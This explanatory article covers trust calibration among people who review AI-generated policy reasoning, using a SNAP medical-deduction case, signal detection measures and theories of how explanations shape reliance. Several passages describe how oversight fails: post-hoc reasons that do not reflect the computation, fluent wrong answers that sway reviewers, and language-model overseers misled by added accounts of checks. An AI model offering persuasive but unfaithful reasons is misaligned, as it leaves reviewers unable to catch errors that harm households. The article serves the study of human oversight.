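# Trust Calibration When People Oversee Machine-Generated Policy Reasoning

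## What the operator sees and what calibrated trust means

Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust in an automated system and the system's reliability. The idea comes from research on cockpits, ships and factories. It now also applies to office work, because government agencies and companies use software to apply written rules to individual cases (benefit claims, reported posts, immigration files) and ask a person to review the results. Much of that software runs on large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to generate more of it. The reviewer usually gets a result with support such as a quoted rule, a score or a paragraph of reasons, and has to decide whether to accept the result.

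### A claim for travel to a clinic

For example, a caseworker might review an application for SNAP, the US food-assistance program once known as food stamps. The applicant is 58 and claims $95 a month in fares to a clinic. *§ 273.9 Income and deductions* of the Code of Federal Regulations lets a household deduct medical expenses above $35 a month, including reasonable transportation to treatment, if the member who has them is elderly or disabled. If the deduction applies, $60 a month of the fares would lower the income the agency counts and could raise the benefit.

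A system processes the file and outputs "not allowed", with a citation to the correct section and three sentences of reasons: "Only elderly or disabled members can deduct medical costs. The applicant is 58, and the program treats people as elderly from age 60. The fares are therefore not deductible." The caseworker must accept or reject this output.

The output is wrong even though the first two sentences are true. The file also includes a letter showing that the applicant receives Social Security disability payments, and under the Code's *§ 271.2 Definitions* anyone who receives them counts as disabled. The file is invented, but it follows a test question that Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, gave to nonprofit caseworkers in Los Angeles. The right answer to that question also depends on the client's age and disability status.

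The caseworker is the *operator*, the person who reviews the output and can accept, change or reject it. The citation and the three sentences are *machine-generated policy reasoning*, which is whatever a system shows to justify applying a rule to a case or recommending an action. If she accepts this output, which is wrong, that is *overreliance*. A likely cause is that she reads the three orderly sentences and doesn't open the letter. This would be an example of *automation bias*, the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own search for and weighing of evidence.

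Without the letter in the file, the output is correct. But the caseworker has met the applicant, who walks with a stick, and she overrides the system because he is plainly disabled. This is *underreliance*, rejecting an output that is right. The CalFresh Guide's *How elderly and disabled are defined* explains that in California the local office cannot decide for itself that someone is disabled; the person has to receive one of the listed benefits. *Appropriate reliance* would mean rejecting the output when the letter is in the file and accepting it when the letter is absent, although its three sentences are identical in both cases.

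Federal auditors count both overpayments and underpayments as errors, since an incorrect benefit costs either the household or the government money. A July 2025 law also ties each state's share of the program's costs to its payment error rate, according to GovExec's *Anthropic, Code for America pilot AI tools for SNAP eligibility support* (2026). Applicants see little of this. California counties must send them a notice explaining the legal basis of each decision, and *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) describes that notice as often the only publicly visible justification for how the rules were applied.

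### The forms the reasoning takes

A few sentences with a citation are one of several forms of reasoning an operator might see. These forms are produced in different ways, which affects how much the operator can learn from them.

A type of display that predates language models shows a risk score or a prediction with a few facts highlighted beside it. *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with such a display, in which 300 online participants imagined working in a university's student support office. For each student, the screen showed a prediction of "graduate" or "dropout". Half of the groups also saw the three facts most in line with that prediction, colored green or red in the student's record. The researchers had fixed the 15 predictions beforehand, 4 of them wrong, and a simple program then picked out facts that fitted. Such highlighting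 is a *post-hoc explanation*, a justification produced after the output is settled. It had no *faithfulness*, which is how far an explanation reflects what actually produced the output. Even wrong predictions came with three supporting facts. The researchers deliberately accepted this because they wanted to study the order of steps in the decision, not the quality of explanations. Highlights computed from a real model would normally have some faithfulness, though an operator would find it hard to tell how much.

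Language models made it easier to show the rule itself. The chatbot that inspired the Los Angeles study, made by the public benefit corporation Nava, explains program rules in plain language, with citations and links to vetted sources (Chen, Esposito and colleagues, *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*). The same approach suits content moderation, where a platform decides whether posts break its rules, because the rulebooks are so long. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) count about 3,000 words in Bluesky's rulebook and more than 26,000 in Meta's. They gave models the text of Bluesky's policy and asked for a decision, a short justification and the supporting excerpts.

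Their results give operators reason to be cautious about quoted rules. When two of the models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, put the same label on a post, they also cited much the same rules. The rank correlation between how often each model cited each rule was 0.82, where 1 would mean an identical ordering. When the labels differed, the correlation fell to 0.58. On posts that Gemma labeled rude and Qwen labeled safe, Gemma more often cited the definition of rudeness and Qwen the exceptions to it. A moderator who saw only one of the two answers would find a relevant rule cited either way. Two of the researchers then judged independently which model had the better policy support in these disagreements, and their agreement was only fair. So checking that a quoted rule exists and is on topic, probably the check most operators would think of, does not settle whether that rule decides the case, and the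 citation in the travel file would have passed this check too.

A *reasoning trace* is the step-by-step text that a language model produces before its answer. The operator may see all of it or only a summary, and a summary can omit the step that went wrong. Gosciak and colleagues generated their suggestions in a similar order, with a prompt that asked for a rationale first and then for the letter of the chosen option. The order alone does not show that the text before an answer caused the answer, because a model's processing may already favor "not allowed" before the first sentence of reasons appears.

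A software agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, shows the operator a plan or command and waits for approval. An agent asked to free disk space might propose deleting a folder and state that company rules permit removing temporary files and that the folder contains only temporary files. The operator then has the same problem as the caseworker, except that a deletion may be impossible to undo. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and reward, a "policy" is a rule for choosing actions, and reviewing an agent trained this way raises the same problem.

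### Taking advice and supervising

How the operator should respond to an output depends on her role. She may be making the decision herself, using the output as advice, or she may be supervising the system by checking a decision it has already made.

A caseworker using the SNAP Policy Navigator, which the nonprofit Code for America and the AI company Anthropic announced in May 2026, is taking advice. She types in a question about the rules and gets a plain-language answer with cited sources and suggested next steps. The product's developers told GovExec that the caseworker still decides eligibility. She would be a supervisor if the county's system had already entered a denial and queued it for her sign-off. The two roles can also overlap. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) describes language models that summarize the evidence on flagged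 posts and draft explanations grounded in the platform's policy for the human moderators who handle reviews and appeals. A moderator hearing an appeal is checking an earlier decision and taking advice on it at the same time.

Someone who takes advice can form her own view before she sees it, and an interface can require this. For example, the screen might hide the system's answer, "not allowed", until she has entered her own. This is a form of *cognitive forcing*, an interface step that makes the operator think before accepting an answer. A supervisor, however, starts from a decision the system has already made. If the system works well, most of the decisions she sees are right, and her job is to find the wrong ones.

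Spillner and colleagues associate a different danger with each role. When the system advises, people may trust it so much that they disregard their own judgment. When people supervise, the system is usually more accurate than they are, and the danger is that they trust it too little to benefit from its accuracy. The claim about supervision seems doubtful for benefits work. An agency may automate decisions because of its caseload and not because the software outperforms its staff, and a supervisor with a long queue has a strong incentive to approve files without checking them closely.

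The caseworker may also have no real chance to do anything else. If she gets half a minute per file and cannot open the disability letter, her signature adds little oversight. *Meaningful human control* is the standard that a person must be more than formally present, with real, informed influence over an automated decision and accountability for it.

### Trust, reliance and the single case

Accepting or rejecting a system's output is a behavior, called *reliance*, while *trust* is an attitude. In *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review that remains a standard reference, Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent (a person or a machine) will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. In their account, beliefs about the system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on the system, and that intention leads to reliance if circumstances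 allow. Workload, time pressure and self-confidence can break the link between trust and reliance. A caseworker who thinks poorly of the tool may accept its output because forty files are waiting, while another who thinks highly of it may overrule it on disability, a subject she knows well. Spillner and colleagues found only a weak correlation between participants' reported trust and how often they followed the system.

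Trust in a system as a whole is also different from trust in one output. Suppose a caseworker knows how often her system is right. *Public Benefits Bench*, from the model-testing company Vals AI, has 459 questions about SNAP, and the leading model, Claude Opus 5, answered about 77% of them correctly. At that rate, 23 of every 100 outputs would be wrong. A caseworker who accepts all 100 makes 23 mistakes, all of them overreliance. One who tries to match the system's record by rejecting 23 outputs at random does worse. On average, she accepts about 18 wrong outputs and rejects about 18 right ones, for a total of about 35 mistakes. Her acceptance rate matches the system's accuracy, but this doesn't help her because she doesn't know which outputs are wrong.

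For this reason, *trust calibration* has to cover how well trust matches reliability both overall and case by case. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out signals from noise, separates sensitivity from the response criterion. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is how well the operator tells wrong outputs from right ones. The *response criterion*, written c, is how much suspicion she needs before she rejects an output. If a scandal makes the caseworker warier of every file, only her criterion changes, so she will reject more wrong outputs and more right ones. If she learns to look for a disability letter whenever a medical deduction comes up, her sensitivity improves.

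By their own account, people seem to vary their trust from one use to the next. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, nearly all in Germany and Switzerland, about false but plausible statements from language models. About 11% described consciously adjusting their trust to the situation, for example when a decision was important. Adjusting to the stakes is sensible, but it mostly shifts the criterion for accepting a statement and does not by itself help anyone recognize a false one.

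### From control rooms to written reasons

The engineer Thomas Sheridan suggested in the 1970s that trust might mediate people's dealings with automation as it does their dealings with each other. In the 1980s Bonnie Muir began to study this in experiments where people ran a simulated pasteurization plant and could leave a pump on automatic or control it by hand. She argued that operators need to calibrate their trust to what the machine can do.

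Accidents and wasted investments made this work urgent. Lee and See describe how the cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. They also cite paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers, undermining their benefits. In 1997, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley called the first kind of failure misuse, when people rely on automation inappropriately, and the second disuse, when they reject what it can do. For single outputs, overreliance and underreliance are close equivalents.

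Lee and See described more exactly how trust can fail to fit. They use "calibration" to mean how closely trust matches the automation's capabilities. Too much trust leads to misuse, and too little leads to disuse. Resolution is how finely people's trust varies with the level of capability. A caseworker who trusts a tool that is right half the time about as much as one that is nearly always right has poor resolution.

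They also ask how specific trust is. Functional specificity means trusting different functions of one system to different degrees. This is useful with a tool like Nava's chatbot, which Gosciak and colleagues tested on 89 questions in two formats. It got 85% right when it was given answer options but 76% when the questions were open-ended, which is how caseworkers are more likely to ask. Temporal specificity means that trust changes as the system's capability changes. The law of July 2025 also expanded SNAP's work requirements, so a tool still using the old manuals would have become less reliable on questions about them as the new rules took effect, with no change in how its answers read.

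Much of this early research concerned autopilots, pumps, alarms and gauges. People who work beside a simple alarm can learn how often it is right, because the leak is either there or not. A caseworker rarely gets such feedback, since she learns that a deduction was wrongly denied only if someone appeals. A gauge also has a fixed physical connection to what it measures, while a paragraph of reasons has no comparable connection to the computation behind an output. Lee and See distinguish information about a system's performance (what it does) from information about its process (how it does it), and they expect people to trust a system whose process they can understand and find suitable. Written reasons look like information about process, but they are only if they faithfully reflect the computation.

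Wording also affects trust. In a review of earlier experiments, Ryser and colleagues report that people find fluent, well-structured answers more trustworthy whether or not they are accurate, and that a confident tone can make a system seem competent when it isn't. References raise trust even when they are irrelevant or made up, although trust typically drops once people check them and find them inaccurate.

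Still, an operator can check an alarm only by looking at the world, whereas she can also check the reasoning in a written explanation. The three sentences in the travel file address the applicant's age but not disability benefits. A caseworker who remembers that the rule covers elderly or disabled members can spot the gap before she opens the file. One who doesn't remember will see a correct citation and an argument that seems to follow.

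## Measuring whether trust matches reliability

To learn whether an interface helps caseworkers spot a gap like that, researchers need a way to score how people respond to right and wrong outputs. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure appropriate reliance and found no settled set of measures. The choice of measure matters because two reasonable measures can rank the same interfaces in opposite orders.

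### Asking people how much they trust the system

The simplest method is a questionnaire. For *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews and had participants rate four statements from 1 to 7, including "I think I can trust the AI." Such ratings record people's attitudes, which can't be read directly from a log of accepted and rejected outputs. But the ratings are hard to compare with reliability. An average of 5 out of 7 doesn't mean the participant thinks the system is right 71% of the time, so no point on the scale marks the correct amount of trust.

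Ratings in percent don't fully solve this, because a researcher can't tell whether a trust rating of 70 expresses an attitude or a guess about accuracy. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 people in the UK an AI system's assessments of skin lesions. For each of 15 cases, participants moved sliders from 0 to 100 to rate their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy. The ratings were strongly correlated, at 0.93 for trust and trustworthiness, 0.91 for trustworthiness and estimated accuracy, and 0.87 for trust and estimated accuracy, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Three similar sliders for every case may invite similar answers, so people may distinguish the three ideas more than these figures suggest.

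Participants in the same study also filled in a final 30-item questionnaire about the system as a whole. They had seen different sets of cases, and the system performed better on some sets than on others. The set a person saw accounted for 6.4% of the variation in case-by-case trust but only 0.2% in the questionnaire score. Of the background factors the researchers tested, only a general inclination to trust AI, which they measured before introducing the system, predicted that score. A questionnaire about a whole system may therefore mostly measure what people already thought.

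Self-reports are also a weak guide to behavior. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on an AI system followed its advice more often, but their self-reports accounted for only about 18% of the variation (a correlation of 0.425). *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that reported trust mainly reflected whether people agreed with a model's verdict, even when its reasoning was flawed. In the hotel experiment, half the participants saw the words that had influenced the AI highlighted. They took its good advice more often than the others but reported about the same trust, averaging 4.40 compared with 4.45 without highlighting.

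### Counting what operators accept

Suppose a system answers 100 yes/no questions about eligibility and gets 80 right. Three operators of similar ability review the answers, each through a different interface. The operator using interface A accepts 76 right answers and 12 wrong ones. The operator using B accepts 79 right and 17 wrong, and the operator using C accepts 72 right and 8 wrong. Because the questions are yes/no, an operator who rejects a wrong answer gets the right one.

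| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted (of 80) | 76 | 79 | 72 |
| Wrong outputs accepted (of 20) | 12 | 17 | 8 |
| Agreement rate | 88% | 96% | 80% |
| Final accuracy | 84% | 82% | 84% |
| Overreliance rate | 60% | 85% | 40% |
| Underreliance rate | 5% | 1.25% | 10% |
| False trust | 13.6% | 17.7% | 10% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.39 | 1.20 | 1.53 |
| Response criterion, c | 0.95 | 1.64 | 0.51 |

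The *agreement rate* is the share of outputs the operator accepts, which for A is (76 + 12) / 100. B looks the most trusted by this measure, and an agency that wanted its staff to use the tool might choose it, even though B's operator makes the most mistakes.

*Final accuracy* is the share of decisions that are right in the end: right outputs accepted plus wrong outputs rejected. For A that is 76 + 8, or 84 in 100. All three operators improve on the 80% that the system would reach alone. What accuracy leaves out is how they got there. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, point out that accuracy can rise simply because people accept more answers from a system that is usually right. They also work out what to expect from an operator who cannot tell right outputs from wrong ones at all:

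expected accuracy = agreement × system accuracy + (1 − agreement) × (1 − system accuracy)

At B's agreement rate, this gives 0.96 × 0.80 + 0.04 × 0.20 = 77.6%, so B's operator adds only 4.4 points by choosing which outputs to reject. The same calculation gives 72.8% for A and 68% for C, so their operators add 11.2 and 16 points respectively.

Their equations also help interpret other experiments. If a paper on yes/no decisions reports only the system's accuracy, the agreement rate and the final accuracy, a reader can calculate how often people accepted or rejected right and wrong outputs. The percentage of cases in which people accepted a right output is (agreement + final accuracy + system accuracy − 100) / 2. For A, this is (88 + 84 + 80 − 100) / 2 = 76, and the other three percentages follow by subtraction.

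Those counts give a separate rate for each failure. The *overreliance rate* is the share of wrong outputs that the operator accepts, which is 12 of 20 for A. The *underreliance rate* is the share of right outputs that she rejects, which is 4 of 80. Either rate is misleading alone, since an operator who rejected everything would have an overreliance rate of zero. Even so, 13 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed measured overreliance and only 8 measured underreliance.

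A score that pools cases of right and wrong advice can rise even when people get no better at rejecting wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised a pooled score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, people overrode it about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%), and the paper warns against concluding that explanations helped anyone tell good advice from bad.

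*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) defines *false trust* as the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, and uses it to compare kinds of explanation. For A, it is 12 of 88, or 13.6%. An auditor reviewing approved files needs this measure, while a manager who wants to know how many wrong outputs get past review needs the overreliance rate. False trust depends heavily on the system's accuracy. If the system were right 95% of the time and A's operator still rejected 40% of wrong outputs and 5% of right ones, false trust would fall to about 3%, although her judgment had not improved.

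### Separating sensitivity from suspicion

We can also use the same counts to calculate the operator's sensitivity and response criterion. The signal she is looking for is a wrong output, so rejecting a wrong output is a hit and rejecting a correct one is a false alarm. With interface A, the hit rate H is 8/20 = 0.40 and the false-alarm rate F is 4/80 = 0.05.

The theory assumes that every output arouses some amount of suspicion. Wrong outputs arouse more on average, but the amounts vary, so they form two overlapping bell curves. The operator rejects whatever arouses more suspicion than her cutoff. The function z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the center. Half the curve lies below the center, so z(0.50) is 0, while z(0.40) is −0.25 and z(0.05) is −1.64. For A:

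d′ = z(H) − z(F) = −0.25 − (−1.64) = 1.39

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)] = −½ [−0.25 + (−1.64)] = 0.95

The two curves are 1.39 standard deviations apart, and the operator's cutoff is 0.95 above the midpoint between them. With B, H is 3/20 and F is 1/80, so the z values are −1.04 and −2.24, d′ is 1.20, and c is 1.64. With C, H is 12/20 and F is 8/80, so the z values are 0.25 and −1.28, d′ is 1.53, and c is 0.51. C's operator is the best at telling wrong outputs from right ones and the most willing to reject outputs. B's operator is the worst at telling them apart and needs the most suspicion before she rejects one.

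These figures are less precise than their two decimal places suggest. B's false-alarm rate is based on a single rejected output, and a second would lower d′ to 0.92. An operator who accepted all 100 outputs would have rates of zero, where z is undefined. A common remedy is to count half a rejection in each group, but with 20 wrong outputs and 80 right ones this gives her a d′ of about 0.54, even though she did not distinguish between them at all.

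Other summaries of the same counts can reverse the ranking by d′. Schoeffer and colleagues score the quality of reliance from 0 to 1, according to where final accuracy falls between the worst and best possible at the observed agreement rate. The scores are 0.67 for A, 0.75 for B and 0.60 for C. When agreement is at or above the system's accuracy, as it is here, the score equals the share of rejections that were correct. B's operator rejected only four outputs and was right about three. The score is useful for comparing people who accept equally often, but across different agreement rates it can be higher for someone who rejects only the most glaring errors.

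*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposed signal detection as a framework for human oversight, covering both inaccurate and unfair outputs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) adds a distinction between whether the relevant cue is accessible, visible and timely and whether the person notices it. A low d′ can result from a problem with the cue's availability or from the person's failure to notice it. A caseworker who can't open the disability letter and one who opens it without seeing why it matters would get the same score, though the first needs a better interface and the second needs training.

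*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) reports an experiment in which 290 people in the UK judged whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some worked alone, some saw recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some explored the evidence with AI help but no recommendation. Accuracy and sensitivity (d′) did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw recommendations needed less evidence before they declared a theme present, which accuracy alone would not have shown. This shift was largest when the recommendation came with an explanation and uncertainty cues. People who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their criterion (c) was no different. Because the signal was the theme and not an error by the AI, c measures how readily people answered "present" and does not directly measure how readily they would reject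 a wrong output.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) treats a flawed recommendation as the signal to be detected, but its overseers were five language models, not people. The researchers attached progressively longer accounts of the checks supposedly done on the recommendations. The overseers caught more than 99% of planted errors throughout, while the most susceptible one went from rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to rejecting 96%. This isn't evidence about human reviewers, but it shows why studies should report false alarms alongside caught errors.

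### What the mistakes cost

A and C both produce 16 mistakes in 100 cases. A's operator accepts 12 wrong outputs and rejects 4 right ones, while C's operator makes 8 mistakes of each kind. C is better if accepting a wrong output does more harm than rejecting a right one, and A is better if it does less. B produces the most mistakes, but it would do the least harm of the three if accepting a wrong output did less than 0.6 times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

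For a software agent, the comparison may be easy. Approving a harmful deletion can destroy a year's files, while refusing a harmless one wastes a few minutes, so C's extra rejections are worth the delay. The comparison is harder for benefit decisions, because accepting a wrong denial and rejecting a right approval both leave an eligible household without money, although the first counts as overreliance and the second as underreliance. An agency would have to split each count by whether the system recommended approval or denial before it could estimate the harm.

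Signal detection theory also gives the best criterion for an operator with a given sensitivity. When both mistakes are equally bad, the best c is the natural logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong outputs, divided by d′. With 80 right and 20 wrong, the ratio is 4 and its logarithm is 1.39. The best criterion for A's operator is therefore 1.39 / 1.39 = 1.00, close to her actual 0.95. B's operator should be at 1.15 and is too lenient at 1.64. C's should be at 0.90 and is too suspicious at 0.51. If she relaxed to 0.90, her accuracy would rise to about 85%, and she would no longer be tied with A's operator. Her present criterion would be the best one if accepting a wrong output were about 1.8 times as bad as rejecting a right one.

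This is a reason to care more about d′ than about c when choosing an interface, since a supervisor can shift c just by telling people which mistakes matter most. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reaches a compatible result with a model of people who decide first and then see advice. A leaning toward acceptance helps when the AI is more accurate than the person and can hurt when the person is more accurate. (The paper treats correct advice as the signal, so a negative c there means a tendency to accept.)

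### Recording the first decision

None of these counts includes what the operator would have decided alone. If she had already concluded that a deduction was not allowed, the system may not have influenced her decision to accept its answer of "not allowed". Schemmer and colleagues therefore have people decide both before and after seeing the advice. In Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 of the 22 experiments used a sequence like this.

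The second decision makes it possible to calculate a *switch rate*, the share of initial disagreements in which the operator adopts the system's answer. Like the agreement rate, it ignores whether the system was right. Schemmer and colleagues replace it with two ratios:

relative AI reliance = times she switched to the system's right answer / times she was wrong at first and the system was right

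relative self-reliance = times she kept her right answer / times she was right at first and the system was wrong

Suppose each operator in the example, working alone, gets 70 of the 100 questions right: 60 of the 80 that the system gets right and 10 of the 20 that it gets wrong. She therefore disagrees with the system 30 times. A's operator switches in 16 of the 20 cases where she should and holds firm in 8 of the 10 where she should, so both ratios are 80%. B's operator switches in 19 of the 20 cases where she should (95%) but holds firm in only 3 of the 10 (30%). Overall, B's operator switches in 87% of disagreements and A's in 60%, and the two ratios show that B's operator usually gives way whether or not the system is right.

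C's operator switches to the system's correct answer in 12 of 20 cases and keeps her own correct answer against wrong advice in all 10. She rejects 12 wrong outputs in total, because in two more cases she starts with the same wrong answer as the system and then changes her mind. The ratios leave out every case where the first decision matches the advice, because Schemmer and colleagues regard such a recovery as collaboration between person and machine rather than reliance. This is a serious omission for written reasoning, because neither ratio counts the cases where the reasoning exposes an error that the person shares with the system. For example, a caseworker might enter "not allowed" herself, read three sentences that deal only with age, realize that she too forgot about disability, and open the letter.

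In the hotel experiment, highlighting raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9%. Relative self-reliance fell from 71.9% to 69.5%, which was not statistically significant. Schemmer and colleagues infer that people had not simply become more willing to follow the AI. That inference seems too confident, because each figure has a standard error of about 3 points, so the data are also compatible with a fall in self-reliance about as large as the rise in AI reliance.

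Studies that record first decisions don't all use the same denominator. The formulas that Raees and Papangelis list define overreliance as abandoning a right first answer for a wrong one, and they divide both overreliance and underreliance by the number of initial disagreements. For interface A, this gives an overreliance rate of 2/30, or 7%, and an underreliance rate of 4/30, or 13%. Counted by output, the rates were 60% and 5%. One paper could therefore report that an operator's main weakness is accepting too much, while another reports that the same operator's main weakness is accepting too little, and a reader who compared only the headline percentages would not know why.

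Asking people to decide before they see the machine's answer itself affects their behavior. Schoeffer and colleagues note that people may anchor on their first answer, and that many real decisions have no such step. Deciding first is also a form of cognitive forcing, because it makes people think through the case themselves. These experiments may therefore overstate how well trust would match reliability for a supervisor who sees the machine's decision first.

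### Approval rates and planted errors

An organization that deploys a system can easily count how often its staff approve the outputs. It usually knows much less about which outputs were wrong, and without that information a high approval rate is nearly uninformative. Suppose the system is right 99 times in 100. A reviewer who rejects only the wrong outputs approves 99% of them, but so does one who rejects 1% at random, and one who approves everything without reading it approves 100%. An approval rate is informative when it is far from the system's known accuracy. If a reviewer approves 96% of the outputs and only 80% are right, at least 16 of every 100 outputs were wrong but approved.

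Collecting enough genuine errors takes a long time. By the usual statistical standards, an agency would need roughly 100 wrong outputs per interface to reliably distinguish a 40% catch rate from a 60% one. If one output in a hundred is wrong, the agency would have to review about 10,000 files per interface, and someone would have to establish which outputs were wrong. The 20 wrong outputs in the worked example would be far too few, because catching 8 of 20 is compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from about 22% to 61%.

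The practical alternative is to slip outputs known to be wrong into the queue and count how many the operator rejects. For a software agent, the planted item could be a harmful command among those awaiting approval. Laboratory researchers get a similar result by choosing which cases participants see. Schemmer and colleagues' AI was 86% accurate, but they selected reviews so that half its advice was wrong. Palod and colleagues also made half the answers in their study wrong.

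Such a high share of errors makes the measurement efficient but changes the task. Suppose an operator with A's sensitivity of 1.39 considers missing an error and rejecting a correct output equally bad, and sets the best criterion for each error rate. When half the outputs are wrong, she catches about 76% of the errors. When one in a hundred is wrong, she accepts nearly everything and catches fewer than 1%. Real people don't follow the formula exactly, and if missing an error were harmful enough, far more suspicion would be justified. But a catch rate from an experiment in which half the outputs are wrong doesn't directly apply to an office where errors are rare.

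Planted errors therefore have to be rare enough that operators don't change how they work, and they have to resemble the mistakes the system makes. A denial that cites the correct section but overlooks the disability letter is a fair test, while one that cites the wrong program is too easy to catch. Planted errors measure only the hit rate, so someone also has to check a sample of genuine outputs, including ones that operators rejected, to estimate false alarms. Otherwise a caseworker who responded to the test by rejecting every decision the system made about medical deductions would get a perfect score.

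## Theories of how an explanation changes trust

Measures like these can show that caseworkers accept more outputs when reasons appear on the screen, but they don't show why. The cause affects what an agency should build, because fuller reasons should help if people accept more after learning from the reasons how the system works, but could make things worse if people accept more because the reasons read well. Researchers have proposed four accounts, based on understanding, persuasion, cost and benefit, and verifiability. Several could be true at once, but each makes a prediction that could prove false.

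### Understanding

Lee and See name purpose as a basis for trust, along with performance and process. Purpose covers why designers built a system and whether people are using it as the designers intended. People also reason from one basis to another. For example, an operator who knows how a system reaches its answers can estimate how well it will do on a case she has not seen.

Suppose the caseworker with the travel claim has read the system's reasons on several medical deductions, and they always mention age but never disability benefits. She concludes that the system checks only age and so will make mistakes on younger disabled applicants. She stops trusting it on medical deductions but still trusts it on rent. If she also learns that its designers built it to answer general questions about the rules, not to read case files, she can understand why it overlooks disability benefits. Lee and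 See argue that trust is sturdier when it rests on several kinds of information rather than one. A caseworker who knows only the tool's past accuracy may abandon it after a bad week, but if she knows why it failed, she can keep using it where it works.

This account is attractive because a lesson from one file carries over to others. It predicts that when people can see the reasoning, their trust will follow its quality more closely. Flawed reasons should lower trust even when they happen to lead to the right answer. If good and bad reasons raise trust by the same amount, the account is wrong. It also assumes that the reasons are faithful and that the operator knows the rules well enough to recognize a sound procedure.

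### Persuasion

A caseworker can rarely observe a system's competence directly, so she looks for signs of it. Among colleagues, a clear and orderly justification is a fair sign that the speaker knows the subject. If she judges a language model the same way, its fluent wrong answer can mislead her even when she is careful.

*Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways an explanation could increase trust. People may take the mere presence of an explanation as evidence that the system is trustworthy, because its designers seem to be trying to make it transparent. A plausible explanation may also make people feel that they understand, which may be enough for them to follow the output without examining it.

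In signal detection terms, persuasion raises the operator's response criterion c and leaves her sensitivity d′ unchanged. The operator of interface A accepted 95% of correct outputs and 60% of wrong ones. If better prose raised her c from 0.95 to 1.25, she would accept about 97% of correct outputs and 71% of wrong ones. The increase is mostly in wrong outputs because she was already accepting nearly all the correct ones.

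The account would be wrong if explanations led people to accept more correct outputs but not more incorrect ones. Its strongest version, in which an explanation's content doesn't matter, would also be wrong if people ignored explanations with no useful content.

### Cost and benefit

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) treats overreliance as a choice. People weigh the effort of checking an output, or of doing the task themselves, against simply accepting the output, which takes no effort. They check when checking takes little enough effort and they value a correct answer enough.

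Suppose 20% of a system's outputs are wrong, and a caseworker considers an accepted error as bad as losing 30 minutes of work. Accepting outputs unread then costs her an average of 0.20 × 30 = 6 minutes per file. Redoing a file takes 10 minutes. If checking the system's reasons takes 8 minutes, because she has to search the file for anything they left out, accepting is her cheapest option. If the interface links each claim to a page in the file and the check takes 2 minutes, checking becomes the cheapest. In general, checking beats accepting when

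q × p × L > k

where p is the system's error rate, L is the loss from an accepted error, q is the share of errors that the check catches, and k is the cost of checking. A 2-minute check that catches only half the errors is still worthwhile, because it saves 0.5 × 0.20 × 30 = 3 minutes. But if the error rate falls to 5%, even a perfect check saves only 1.5 minutes, and she goes back to accepting. By this reasoning, people will check a system less as it improves, and they may be right to.

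In this formula, L is the loss the caseworker herself feels. A household that wrongly loses a deduction bears most of the harm, so she may check less than the household would want, even if she perfectly weighs the consequences for herself.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account in five experiments with 731 online participants, who had to find the right exit from a maze with help from a simulated AI. In most experiments, the AI was right 80% of the time. On the largest mazes, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they saw the AI's route highlighted than when they saw only its answer. Highlighting made no clear difference on small mazes, which people could easily solve alone, or on medium mazes, where the researchers had predicted that it would. Written directions ("left, up, right") were laborious to follow, and overreliance was no lower with them than with the answer alone. Raising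 the bonus for each correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance.

These results fit the account well, but the task favored it, because whenever the AI was wrong, its route passed through a wall, and anyone who followed the route could see the error. Nothing in the travel file's three sentences reveals the mistake in this way, because the mistake lies in something they leave out. Explanations as easy to check as a highlighted route are also scarce. In *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, Vasconcelos observed that developers have few techniques whose results take much less work to check than doing the task itself.

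### Verifiability

The cost-benefit account concerns whether the operator will check an answer, while Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, focus on whether a check can settle it. They argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the person confirm the answer, and that confirming it must be easier than solving the problem again. They compare a useful explanation to the solution of a hard mathematical puzzle, which may take a very long time to find but little time to check.

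Two explanations in the same format can differ in whether they let a person verify the system's answer. If someone asks where Einstein was born and the system highlights a sentence from a trusted source that names Ulm, that sentence is enough to confirm the answer. But if the system calls a film review positive and highlights some praise, the person still can't tell whether the label is right, because the rest of the review may be damning.

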